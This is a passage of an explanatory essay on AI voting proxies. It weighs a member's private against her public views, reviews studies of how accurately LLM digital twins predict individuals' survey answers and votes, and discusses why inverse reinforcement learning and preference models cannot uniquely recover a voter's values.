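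The secret ballot is the best argument for following the private view. It lets people vote without fear of retaliation from their neighbours, employers or landlords, which is very close to the setting in Kuran's definition of a private preference. If the member would vote against the plan in secret, a proxy that follows the delegate standard should do the same. If it voted according to her forum posts, the social pressure that shaped those posts would also decide her ballot, even though she could have escaped that pressure by voting herself.

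On the other hand, the member may stand by her public view rather than her private one. People sometimes commit themselves in public because they expect to be tempted later. She may have argued for early repairs so that a bill would not change her mind, and the message to her sister may be only a grumble. If she had promised a neighbour her support, the neighbour would also have good reason to complain about a proxy that broke the promise. And she might exaggerate to her sister for sympathy, just as she might exaggerate her public spirit on the forum.

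More private data could settle some of this. If she told several people the same thing over several months, it was probably not a passing mood. If she wrote that she couldn't say it on the forum, she was concealing a view. A record of her votes in earlier secret ballots would be better still, because it would show which view she usually acts on.

But no number of messages can show which view she wants to prevail if she has never decided. She might accurately predict that she would vote against the boiler in private, and still hope that she wouldn't. For a secret ballot, her private view seems the better default when the evidence for it is clear, because she would probably vote that way. She should be able to tell the proxy to keep her public commitments instead. If the cooperative votes by show of hands, the delegate standard may favour her public view, since her neighbours would see her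 vote.

A proxy that follows her private view could also expose it. Event Horizon's agents give reasons for their votes, and a published reason that mentioned her message would reveal what she had chosen to hide. Even without a published reason, her neighbours might guess that a single vote against the plan was hers.

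## How accurately do AI systems predict one person's views?

A proxy that reads only the cooperative member's forum posts misses the views she keeps to herself. Researchers have supplied much of this missing information by giving LLMs transcripts of long private interviews or hundreds of survey answers. They then compare the models' predictions with the same people's answers to other questions. Published scores range from about 50% to 90%. Much of that variation comes from how researchers measure accuracy and what they ask about, and less comes from differences between the models.

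### What a score has to beat

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the model picks the person's exact answer, but it means little without a baseline. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested digital twins on 150 multiple-choice survey questions. Random guessing matched 35% of people's answers, and always choosing the most common answer to each question matched 59.3%. A twin that scored 60% would therefore do barely better than a method that uses no information about the individual.

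Normalised accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. Always choosing the most common answer is 59.3% accurate. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks, so this baseline's normalised accuracy is 0.593 / 0.795, or about 0.75.

On questions with a numerical scale, researchers often give credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer) / (length of the scale)

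If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin predicts 6, the prediction is off by 1 on a scale that spans 6 points, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure is generous, because a model that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly along a sliding scale. Two studies can both report 75% accuracy even though one counts only exact matches and the other gives partial credit for near misses.

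### Two kinds of correlation

Researchers also report correlations between people's answers and their twins' predictions, and they calculate them in two ways. They can take one person and compare her answers with her twin's across many questions, or take one question and compare many people with their twins. The results can be completely different. Suppose three members of the cooperative rate three proposals from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and a digital twin predicts each person's ratings:

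| Proposal | Ana | Ana's twin | Ben | Ben's twin | Chloe | Chloe's twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mend the leaking roof | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Raise the service charge | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plant more trees | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Each of these invented predictions is off by one point, so none matches exactly, but the twins score 0.83 when near misses count. Across the three proposals, the correlation between a person's ratings and their twin's is 0.96 for Ana, 0.96 for Ben and 0.98 for Chloe. For each proposal, the correlation across the three people is 0. The twins' ratings show that everyone wants a sound roof and nobody wants to pay more, but not who feels more strongly.

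Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used it to build digital twins with six LLMs. The twins' average accuracy over 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, depending on the LLM. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce.

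The correlation across people is the better test of whether a proxy represents a particular person, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee correct votes. Suppose Ana rates a proposal 3 and Ben rates it 5, while their twins predict 5 and 7. The predictions rank Ana and Ben in the right order, but Ana's proxy would vote for a proposal she opposes.

### Early results from Brazil

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test of AI predictions against the party line. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula on the left and Bolsonaro on the right.

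The researchers fine-tuned six LLMs on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the choices of the other half. For each new person, a model saw none of the person's own choices, only a short description, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro. LLaMA-2 7B did best, with 76.7% correct, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo with 70.4%. Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B each got about 69%. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, got 50%, the same as random guessing.

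Gudiño and colleagues compared the LLMs with a "bundle rule" that always picks the proposal from the candidate on the volunteer's side of politics. They divided the choices by the volunteer's politics and the candidate's programme, and the LLMs beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing volunteers and Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time, while every LLM was right at least 80% of the time. The LLMs also got 65% to 77% right when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

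The bundle rule is a weak baseline, however, because the LLMs had learned from thousands of other volunteers' choices. A rule that picked whichever proposal those volunteers usually preferred might also have done well, and unlike the bundle rule, it could have chosen between two of Lula's proposals. The LLMs would also make the same predictions for any two people with the same description. They may have outperformed the bundle rule by learning what left-wing graduates in Rio tend to like, without representing any one of them.

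The models were also sensitive to the order of the two proposals. When the researchers swapped it, some models changed their answers so often that their consistency fell below 70%. Without fine-tuning, and with the randomness in their output turned off, they always chose the first proposal. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that LLMs were not ready for use in a full system of augmented democracy. Newer models can make useful predictions without training on other people's choices if they receive much more information about the person.

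### Two hours of interview

Park and colleagues supplied that information for 1,052 American adults, whom they chose to resemble the population in age, sex, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and opinions for about two hours and produced a transcript of about 6,500 words on average. Participants then took the General Social Survey (GSS), which covers politics, religion, family, work and confidence in institutions, along with a personality test and several games for real money. The researchers first released the study in 2024 and have since rerun it with Claude Opus 5.5. They put what they had collected about a person into the prompt and asked the model to answer as that person would. The results on the GSS were:

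| Method | Exact matches | Gain over the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | |
| Claude with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.4 points |
| Claude with demographic details | 60.4% | 1.1 points |
| Claude with other survey answers | 69.3% | 10.0 points |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 10.1 points |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 13.5 points |
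| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 20.2 points |

The interview closed half of the gap between the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer and the person's own consistency, and the interview and survey together closed two-thirds of it. If these rates carried over to the cooperative's forty votes a year, the best of these twins would vote differently from the member about 11 times, and the most-common-answer rule would do so about 16 times. The member would differ from herself about 8 times if the cooperative asked her everything again. The rule also benefits from the other participants' answers to the same question, which no proxy would have before a vote.

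Two more elaborate comparisons also used other participants' answers. A conventional statistical model, trained on those answers and given each new person's demographic details and survey answers, matched 72.6% of the new person's answers, almost the same as Claude. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller LLM that the researchers fine-tuned on the interviews and surveys, reached 75.2%. With only demographic details, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so most of its gain came from knowing more about the person. These methods suit a pollster who can ask some people and predict the rest, but the cooperative can't collect half of its members' votes on the boiler to predict the others.

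Park and colleagues then removed parts of the interviews to see what had helped. When they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of conversation kept roughly three-quarters of the gain over demographic details. When they replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, which kept the content but not the person's phrasing, accuracy was 68.7%. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the content. The result helps to address the concern that past writing may have improved predictions in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment partly by revealing a person's style.

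The researchers also tested whether each twin answered more like its own person or like the underlying model. For 200 participants, they compared the twin's answers with the person's and with those Claude gave when it had no information about anyone. Twins given only demographic details agreed with this generic version on 75% of questions and with the real person on 61%. Twins given the interview and survey agreed with the generic version on 64% and with the real person on 73%.

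Some correct answers would not help a voting proxy, because the GSS asks about people's circumstances as well as their opinions. For example, one participant mentioned being enrolled at school, from which a model could infer that they had no supervisor at work, but this reveals nothing about how they would vote. The researchers removed GSS questions that overlapped closely with the interview. Even so, they estimate that the transcripts directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on what people in general tend to say.

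The extra information didn't improve predictions in the money games, in which participants chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographic details, and 0.28 when always predicting the average choice. People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when it costs them money. The boiler vote involves both the member's opinion and 8% more of her money, so it is hard to know which of these results applies to it.

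### Five hundred answers and new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much less encouraging results for the people in Twin-2K-500. In the dataset's first test, the twins had an average accuracy of 72% and a normalised accuracy of 88%, but they were not compared with twins that had only demographic details. The researchers made that comparison in 19 new studies with people from the same dataset, and published their plans in advance. In total, 1,784 people took part. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with the person's earlier answers in its prompt. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share an article on social media.

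| Information about the person | Accuracy, counting near misses | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no LLM | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers, which took people almost two and a half hours to give, raised accuracy by 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about them. The improvement over demographic details was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation across people rose more, but only to about 0.2. (It isn't exactly zero for the model without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

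To see what a correlation of 0.2 would mean for a vote, suppose that half of the members favour a proposal and that the proxies also vote for it half the time. For yes-or-no answers split in this way, the share of correct votes is:

correct votes = (1 + correlation) / 2

With a correlation of 0.197, the proxies would get about 60% of the votes right. They would get about 57% right with the correlation of 0.145 obtained from demographic details, and 50% by guessing at random. These are rough estimates because most of the outcomes in these studies were not yes-or-no questions.

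Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy barely changes. For example, two people with similar demographics might rate a feeling at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic details might predict 3 for both, while twins with all the answers might predict 3 and 5. The second pair of predictions is in the right order, but all four predictions are wrong by one point. The researchers consider the twins modestly useful for estimating who is more receptive to a policy, but barely better than the LLM alone at predicting whether one person will agree with it.

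### Why the interviews did better

Park and colleagues' twins scored about 12 points higher than predictions based on demographic details, while Peng and colleagues' twins scored almost no higher. The choice of model probably explains little of this difference. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no clear improvement. In Park and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-27B matched 69.0% of answers even before fine-tuning, with the interview and survey in its prompt.

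The accuracy measures explain some of this result. When near misses count, even random answers score 0.629, which leaves less room for improvement than a test of exact matches would. But the correlation of 0.197 is also low, and the accuracy measure can't explain that.

A better explanation is that the two research groups gave the models different kinds of information. Of the 500 questions in Twin-2K-500, 279 measured personality and 85 measured cognitive ability. Others covered prices, attitudes to risk and money, and well-known experiments on faulty reasoning. No section dealt with policy opinions, though the demographic questions asked about party and ideology. Park and colleagues' interviews covered people's lives and their views on society, and their survey condition used some GSS answers to predict others. Zhang and Ma's results also support this explanation. When they predicted answers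 to a personality test, a little closely related information about a person worked nearly as well as everything they had.

Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using up to 650 people's answers to that question and each person's 500 earlier answers. The correlation across people between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. So part of the problem lies in the data, which may contain little information about the new questions, and a more capable LLM would not fix that. People's answers to such questions may also be partly random, as Jenke and King found.

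### Whose votes are easier to predict?

Gudiño and colleagues found that all six models predicted left-wing volunteers' choices better than those of conservatives or centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of non-graduates. This held even when they trained the models on equal numbers of people from each group. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, but they were most accurate for people with moderate political views and for those who attended religious services moderately often.

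The two studies seem to disagree about people in the political centre, perhaps because they used different tasks. In the Brazilian study, people chose between proposals from a left-wing and a right-wing candidate, and describing someone as a centrist hardly helps to predict which she will pick. Peng and colleagues used a scale on which near misses counted towards accuracy. Their twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a twin that stays near the middle is accurate for a moderate because the moderate's own answers are typical.

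Better information can reduce some of these inequalities. With only demographic details, Park and colleagues' twins were 6.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted education group than for the worst. With the interview and survey, that gap shrank to 2.7 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently the groups themselves answered the questions. The income gap also fell, from 3.7 points to 2.6, but the gap for religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

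The models can also lean towards particular answers whoever they represent. Peng and colleagues' twins were more willing than the people they represented to pay taxes for better healthcare, more favourable to regulating hidden fees and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Park and colleagues found almost no general lean to the left or right across 92 GSS questions. Both findings can be true because errors in opposite directions on different questions cancel out in an average.

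### Partisan, local and unfamiliar votes

Votes are easiest to predict when most people agree or when a person's known politics determines their choice. Every model in the Brazilian study exceeded 80% accuracy when predicting left-wing volunteers' choices about Lula's proposals. But a simple baseline also does well on such votes.

Votes that cut across party lines are harder to predict. The Brazilian models did worse than the bundle rule in only three comparisons, all involving left-wing volunteers and proposals from Bolsonaro's programme. LLMs also make people seem more ideologically consistent than they are. The average correlation between a person's ideology and their other attitudes was 0.26 among Park and colleagues' participants, but 0.57 among the twins given demographic details and still 0.38 among those given the interview and survey. A proxy with this fault would too often vote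 the party line for a conservative who supports a higher minimum wage.

This may help explain why Peng and colleagues found lower correlations in politics than in other subjects, even though party labels should help most there. One of their political studies asked about people who donate to both parties, and a participant's own party doesn't help much in predicting their opinion of such donors. Correlations were also lower where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, because the twins seemed to choose that answer too often.

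A person's vote is especially hard to predict when many people reject the answer that an LLM tends to give. Zhang and Ma included a scenario about accepting a vaccine, which psychologists use to study people's reluctance to cause harm by acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did in the five models with reported figures. Proxies making those decisions would have accepted the vaccine for almost everyone, including most of the people who would have refused it.

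AI systems also have difficulty predicting people's views in new circumstances. Zhang and Ma predicted people's answers during the Covid-19 pandemic and told the models the date and what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but their predictions did not become consistently more accurate. The boiler vote may also depend on recent events, such as a cold week or a neighbour's letter.

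*Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University of China, is the closest test to the cooperative's situation. The researchers interviewed 92 residents of one urban community for about two hours each. The residents told their life stories and answered 50 questions about local matters, including parking, property management, disputes between neighbours and how to share the cost of installing a lift. The researchers then tested 18 LLMs on 60 of the residents, giving the models each person's life story, up to ten of their answers to other questions, or both.

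The best model, GLM-5, matched 49.7% of the answers when given both kinds of information, and a small model fine-tuned for the task reached 51.6%. Both figures are well below Park and colleagues' 72.8%, but the questions were also harder to guess, with chance at about 21% instead of 35%. However, the researchers had picked the 60 residents whose answers were the most complete and clearest, and some questions were about facts, such as whether the building had a lift. A proxy would probably do worse if it had to predict only opinions, for people who expressed themselves less clearly.

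The life stories raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 percentage points when the models had none of the person's other answers, and by 3.1 points when they had some. Larger models had no advantage, and GPT-5 scored 47.7%. After training on only one of the nine subjects, the small fine-tuned model matched 49.5% of answers on the other eight. So a model given someone's history can predict some of their answers to local questions, though this one was still wrong about half the time.

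None of these studies asked a participant's spouse or closest friend to make the same predictions. A neighbour who has known the cooperative member for ten years might predict her view on the boiler more accurately than any of these models, or he might just assume that she agrees with him.

Chen and colleagues suggest that life stories leave so much uncertain because people can draw different conclusions from the same events. Two residents of the same age might disagree about sharing the cost of a lift because one has pooled money with her neighbours all her life and the other has always had to pay for everything alone. Their votes would be easy to predict from their histories. But another woman who had always paid for everything alone might have concluded that nobody else should have to, and her interview transcript would not show this difference unless she told the interviewer what she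 had concluded.

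## Why can the same record fit different values?

The same voting record can fit different values because a vote also depends on the person's beliefs about the facts and her way of deciding, which could be an hour of careful thought or a glance at how her sister voted. The record contains only the vote. Inferring her values from it is like finding the sides of a rectangle from its area. A room of 12 square metres could be 3 metres by 4 or 2 metres by 6, and measuring the area again won't settle which. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the evidence equally well and more evidence of the same kind can't separate them.

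### Five votes and three worldviews

Rosa lives in a small town that decides many questions by referendum. Her AI proxy has a record of her last five votes, but nothing she has written. She might care most about the poor, distrust central government, or feel loyal to her town. Each of these worldviews explains every vote:

| Proposal | Rosa's vote | If she cares about the poor | If she distrusts central government | If she is loyal to the town |
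|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the health ministry replace the town clinic with a regional hospital | Against | Poor patients can't afford the journey | The ministry would gain control | The town would lose its clinic |
| Let the town council set bus fares instead of the transport ministry | For | The council promises lower fares | A ministry would lose power | The town would run its own buses |
| Clear a street of cheap homes for a national motorway | Against | Tenants would lose their homes | The state would take the land | The road would split the town |
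| Replace the national heating fund with one run by the town | For | The council expects to pay poor households more | A ministry would lose power | Neighbours would help neighbours |
| Let the education ministry merge the town's school with one in the city | Against | Poor families can't pay for the bus | The ministry would gain control | Children would leave the town |

The sixth proposal would pay part of the town's taxes into a national fund for poorer regions. Rosa will probably vote in favour if she cares most about the poor, and against if she distrusts central government or puts her town first.

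Suppose the three worldviews start out equally likely, and each gives every one of her five votes a probability of 90%. The proxy updates by multiplying each worldview's starting probability by the probability of the five votes under that worldview, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. It multiplies all three by the same number, so each stays at one third, as it would after 500 such votes. If one worldview predicts that her sixth vote will be "for" and the other two predict "against", each with 90% probability, the proxy's best guess is "against", with a 63% chance of being right ((0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3).

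The proxy would learn more from a question on which the worldviews disagree, such as whether Rosa would accept a national heating fund that paid poor households more than the town's fund does. If people answer it in line with their worldview 90% of the time, a "yes" raises the probability that she cares most about the poor from 33% to 82%, and a "no" lowers it to 5%. On average, her answer raises the proxy's chance of getting the sixth vote right from 63% to 82%.

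A "no" would still leave open whether Rosa distrusts central government or is loyal to the town, because a yes-or-no question can split three possibilities into only two groups. The proxy could then ask whether she would support merging the town council with two neighbouring ones if the joint council could take over policing from the ministry.

Like real people, Rosa may hold all three values to some degree, so her sixth vote depends on how she weighs them. Votes where all three values would lead her to the same choice reveal almost nothing about those weights. One worldview would usually fit a real record slightly better than the others, and a very long record might eventually show which one, but few people vote often enough for that.

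Political scientists have a similar problem when they use legislators' votes to estimate each one's ideal point, the position on a policy scale that the legislator most prefers. Kalandrakis showed in *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points* that votes alone can't locate these points "no matter how large" the record is, unless researchers make further assumptions about the shape of legislators' preferences or know where the alternatives lie on the scale. For example, a legislator might vote to raise health spending from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale. If she likes a policy less the further it is from her ideal point in either direction, that point must be above 4. But if we know only that she voted for a change, it could just as well have been a cut from 6 to 4.

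When the positions of the alternatives are known, votes limit where the voter's ideal point can be. *Rationalizable voting* (Kalandrakis, 2010) uses these limits to predict future votes. An LLM can often estimate the positions by reading the proposals. But in Rosa's case, the proxy also has to choose the scale, because keeping the clinic is at one end of three different scales: from rich to poor, from central to local power, and from outsiders to neighbours.

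### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists study a general form of this problem as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total score. In IRL, the program is given the behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it. For example, it might use records of someone's driving to infer how she weighs speed against safety.

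Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why behaviour doesn't determine the reward. First, a reward that is the same for every action fits anything a person does, because no action is better than another. Second, doubling every reward doesn't change any decision. Third, a person's behaviour may be the best possible under two quite different rewards, as Rosa's is.

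Doubling the scores is harmless because it changes none of Rosa's votes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats two rewards as equivalent if they would lead to the same behaviour in every possible task. A proxy therefore only has to settle the questions about Rosa's mind that could change one of her votes. The ambiguity in her record matters because it affects her sixth vote. More data may not remove such an ambiguity. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several reward functions typically fit a data source even with infinite data. Different evidence can help more. For one simple class of problems, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the behaviour of two suitably different agents with the same reward determines that reward, up to an added constant.

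### When people may be choosing badly

These methods usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her reasoning, biases and bad habits. Her policy, π, specifies what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward fit her if:

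p(R) = π

To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows the person's policy, π, perfectly. The AI still can't recover the person's reward function, R, because it doesn't know their planner, the process that turns rewards into a policy. Any reward function fits π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

They describe three pairs that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate, because none of them tells us anything about the person beyond what she does:

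| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to cast exactly the votes she casts |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to vote differently and fails every time |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and votes by reflex |

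We usually reject contrived explanations with Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate π, so none can be much simpler than π. But a program for a degenerate pair needs only π and a few extra lines, so all three pairs are about as simple as possible.

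A realistic pair would probably take more lines than a degenerate one, because it has to specify both what Rosa values and how far her choices fall short of it in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need a figure for each such effect. With invented totals, if π takes 10,000 lines, a degenerate pair might take 10,010 and a realistic pair 12,000. Occam's razor would then favour the conclusion that Rosa's choices always match what she wants.

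A rule that excluded all three degenerate pairs would still allow the realistic pair with both parts reversed, in which Rosa wants the opposite of what she seems to want and plans in exactly the wrong way. The two reversals cancel out, so this pair predicts the same choices as the realistic one, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

The claim that the realistic pair is more complex is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If the shortest way to generate Rosa's behaviour used her real values and habits of thought, the realistic pair would be about as simple as the others. They argue that this is unlikely because people disagree about what counts as rational and nobody has found a simple way to work out people's values from their behaviour. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a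 language in which the realistic pair can be written as a single character. Their argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### How far this applies to voting

If a proxy knew π and only had to vote as Rosa would, it wouldn't need to know her reward, because all of these pairs would produce the same votes. The choice between them matters when a proxy tries to correct her mistakes, as it would under the trustee standard. Under the fully rational pair, Rosa makes no mistakes, so the proxy changes nothing. Under the anti-rational pair, every vote is a mistake, so the proxy reverses them all. Under the indifferent pair, any vote is as good as any other. So a proxy can't improve on Rosa's votes by studying her behaviour alone, and has to make assumptions about which of her choices are errors.

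People make such assumptions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational, which we could not do without shared assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. For example, nobody would seriously suggest that a neighbour has voted against her own wishes in every election.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend a more precise assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make good use of limited time and attention. On this view, many errors are reasonable shortcuts, and a choice someone made after long thought is better evidence of her values than one she made in a hurry. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and expected them to be extremely hard to apply. But a rough version of the assumption is enough to reject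 the anti-rational Rosa, and an LLM has probably learned one in training.

These shared assumptions don't help us choose between Rosa's three original worldviews, though, because all of them are normal. Two ordinary people can even want opposite things and act the same way. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want to win the money and believe, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is better.

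A tenant might vote for a limit on rents because she wants cheap housing and thinks the limit will provide it. A landlord who owns new flats might vote for the same limit because it exempts new buildings and he expects the resulting shortage to let him charge more. Someone who saw only their votes would conclude that they agreed about housing.

### Why stated reasons help

Armstrong and Mindermann say that in practice we could find out what Alice wanted by watching her in other circumstances, such as a game in which she knew Bob's cards. With voters, it is easier to ask for their reasons or read the ones they have already given. If Rosa had written that she opposed closing the clinic because her neighbour couldn't afford the bus to the hospital, her concern for the poor would become by far the most likely explanation.

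Adding a person's stated reasons doesn't formally escape the result. Speaking and writing are also behaviour, so π includes them, and a planner that misreports its own reasons could fit any reward. Reasons help only if we also assume that people usually mean what they say, which is reasonable, but less so for posts they wrote to win an argument.

People may also be wrong about their own motives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in some psychological theories, people's reasons mainly justify what they do and rarely cause it. They argue that an AI could still use these reasons if it aims to act on a basis the person would consider justified. This only partly helps a proxy under the delegate standard. If Rosa really votes out of loyalty to her town but sincerely explains each vote by the needs of the poor, a proxy that believed her would get the sixth vote wrong, though it could still defend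 that vote in terms she accepts.

### When a factual belief turns out to be false

Another reply is that a proxy only needs to vote correctly, so if it can predict Rosa's votes, it doesn't matter whether she casts them to help the poor or the town. This works as long as the facts and the issues stay roughly the same.

Suppose Rosa does care most about the poor. She voted for the town's heating fund because she believed the council's claim that it would pay poor households more, and she has since voted twice to renew it. Before the next renewal, an auditor finds that the fund pays them a third less than the national scheme did. Rosa reads the report and decides to vote against renewal because her belief about the fund has changed, though her values haven't. A proxy that had learned only the pattern in her votes would support the fund a fourth time.

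If she had voted out of distrust or loyalty, the audit would probably not have changed her mind, and the proxy would have been right. So until the audit, nothing in her votes could show whether the proxy would fail. A developer who tested it on her earlier votes might have found it perfectly accurate. (If Rosa hadn't heard about the audit, the proxy would also face the earlier question of whether to vote as she would today or as she would if she were informed.)

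New issues cause the same problem. If a charity from another city offers to take over the clinic, the rule "Rosa votes against ministries" gives no answer. IRL researchers often prefer learning a person's reward to imitating her behaviour because a reward can apply in situations where nobody has observed her. But this only helps if the reward is right. A proxy that had wrongly concluded that Rosa votes out of loyalty to the town would be just as wrong after the audit as one that copied her votes, and it could give a better-sounding explanation.

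An LLM doesn't need separate entries for Rosa's values and beliefs to handle the audit. If its prompt contained the auditor's report and a post in which she explained her support for the fund, it could probably work out that she would change her vote. But it would need the post to identify which fact her support depended on, because her votes don't contain that information.

### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

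So far, the difficulty has been to find out what Rosa wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that what people want always takes the form most AI researchers expect, a set of preferences. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, in which researchers treat a person's values as preferences and try to satisfy them. The approach is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on giving AI systems human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

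In this technical sense, a preference is only a ranking of two options, without the person's reasons for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without those reasons, an AI is unlikely to extend her preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. Rosa's preference for the town's heating fund is an example. A ranking can also reflect things that aren't values, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and momentary fads.

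Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her, such as fairness or local control. She then weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can, and finally decides. An AI might learn too little about the first two stages from decisions alone, so the researchers suggest also using what LLMs have learned about the meanings of words such as "fair".

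It may not always be possible to weigh values against each other. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such options can be good or bad in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. If Rosa thought a clinic and a school were equally good, a slight improvement to the clinic would make her prefer it, but if she can't compare them, the same improvement may not settle her choice.

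*The Specification Trap* (2025) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality can't be measured on a common scale. If Berlin is right, no consistent utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a single number) can completely represent a person's values.

A yes-or-no ballot doesn't show whether a voter can compare the two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Some people who reverse their survey answers may therefore have been answering a question their values don't settle, rather than changing their minds or making a mistake.

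Values also depend on social roles, since a person has different aims and duties as a parent and as a worker. If Rosa were treasurer of the clinic, she might vote to cut its opening hours because a treasurer has to balance the budget. A proxy that took this for her own view would misrepresent her in the next referendum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the norms of its own role rather than try to match someone's preferences. A good assistant would admit that it isn't certain what the person wants and would not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. That standard is harder to apply to Rosa's proxy, because it would leave hard choices to her, and she appointed the proxy to make some of them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that the norms of a role can conflict in ways that nobody can rank.

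The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the standard model of preferences with a money pump argument, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. Suppose Rosa prefers a ten-bed clinic to a nine-bed one, but can't compare either with a new school wing. In the first year, the town offers to swap its ten-bed clinic for the wing. In the second, it offers to swap the wing for a nine-bed clinic. If Rosa accepts any exchange that doesn't seem worse to her, she accepts both and ends up with nine beds when she could have kept ten. Someone who could rank all three options would avoid this loss, which suggests that a rational person should be able to rank everything.

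Following Elliott Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that Rosa can avoid the loss without ranking every option, as long as she never accepts one she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She refuses the nine-bed clinic because she has already given up the ten-bed one. A proxy could follow the same rule if it kept a record of the options it had rejected for her.

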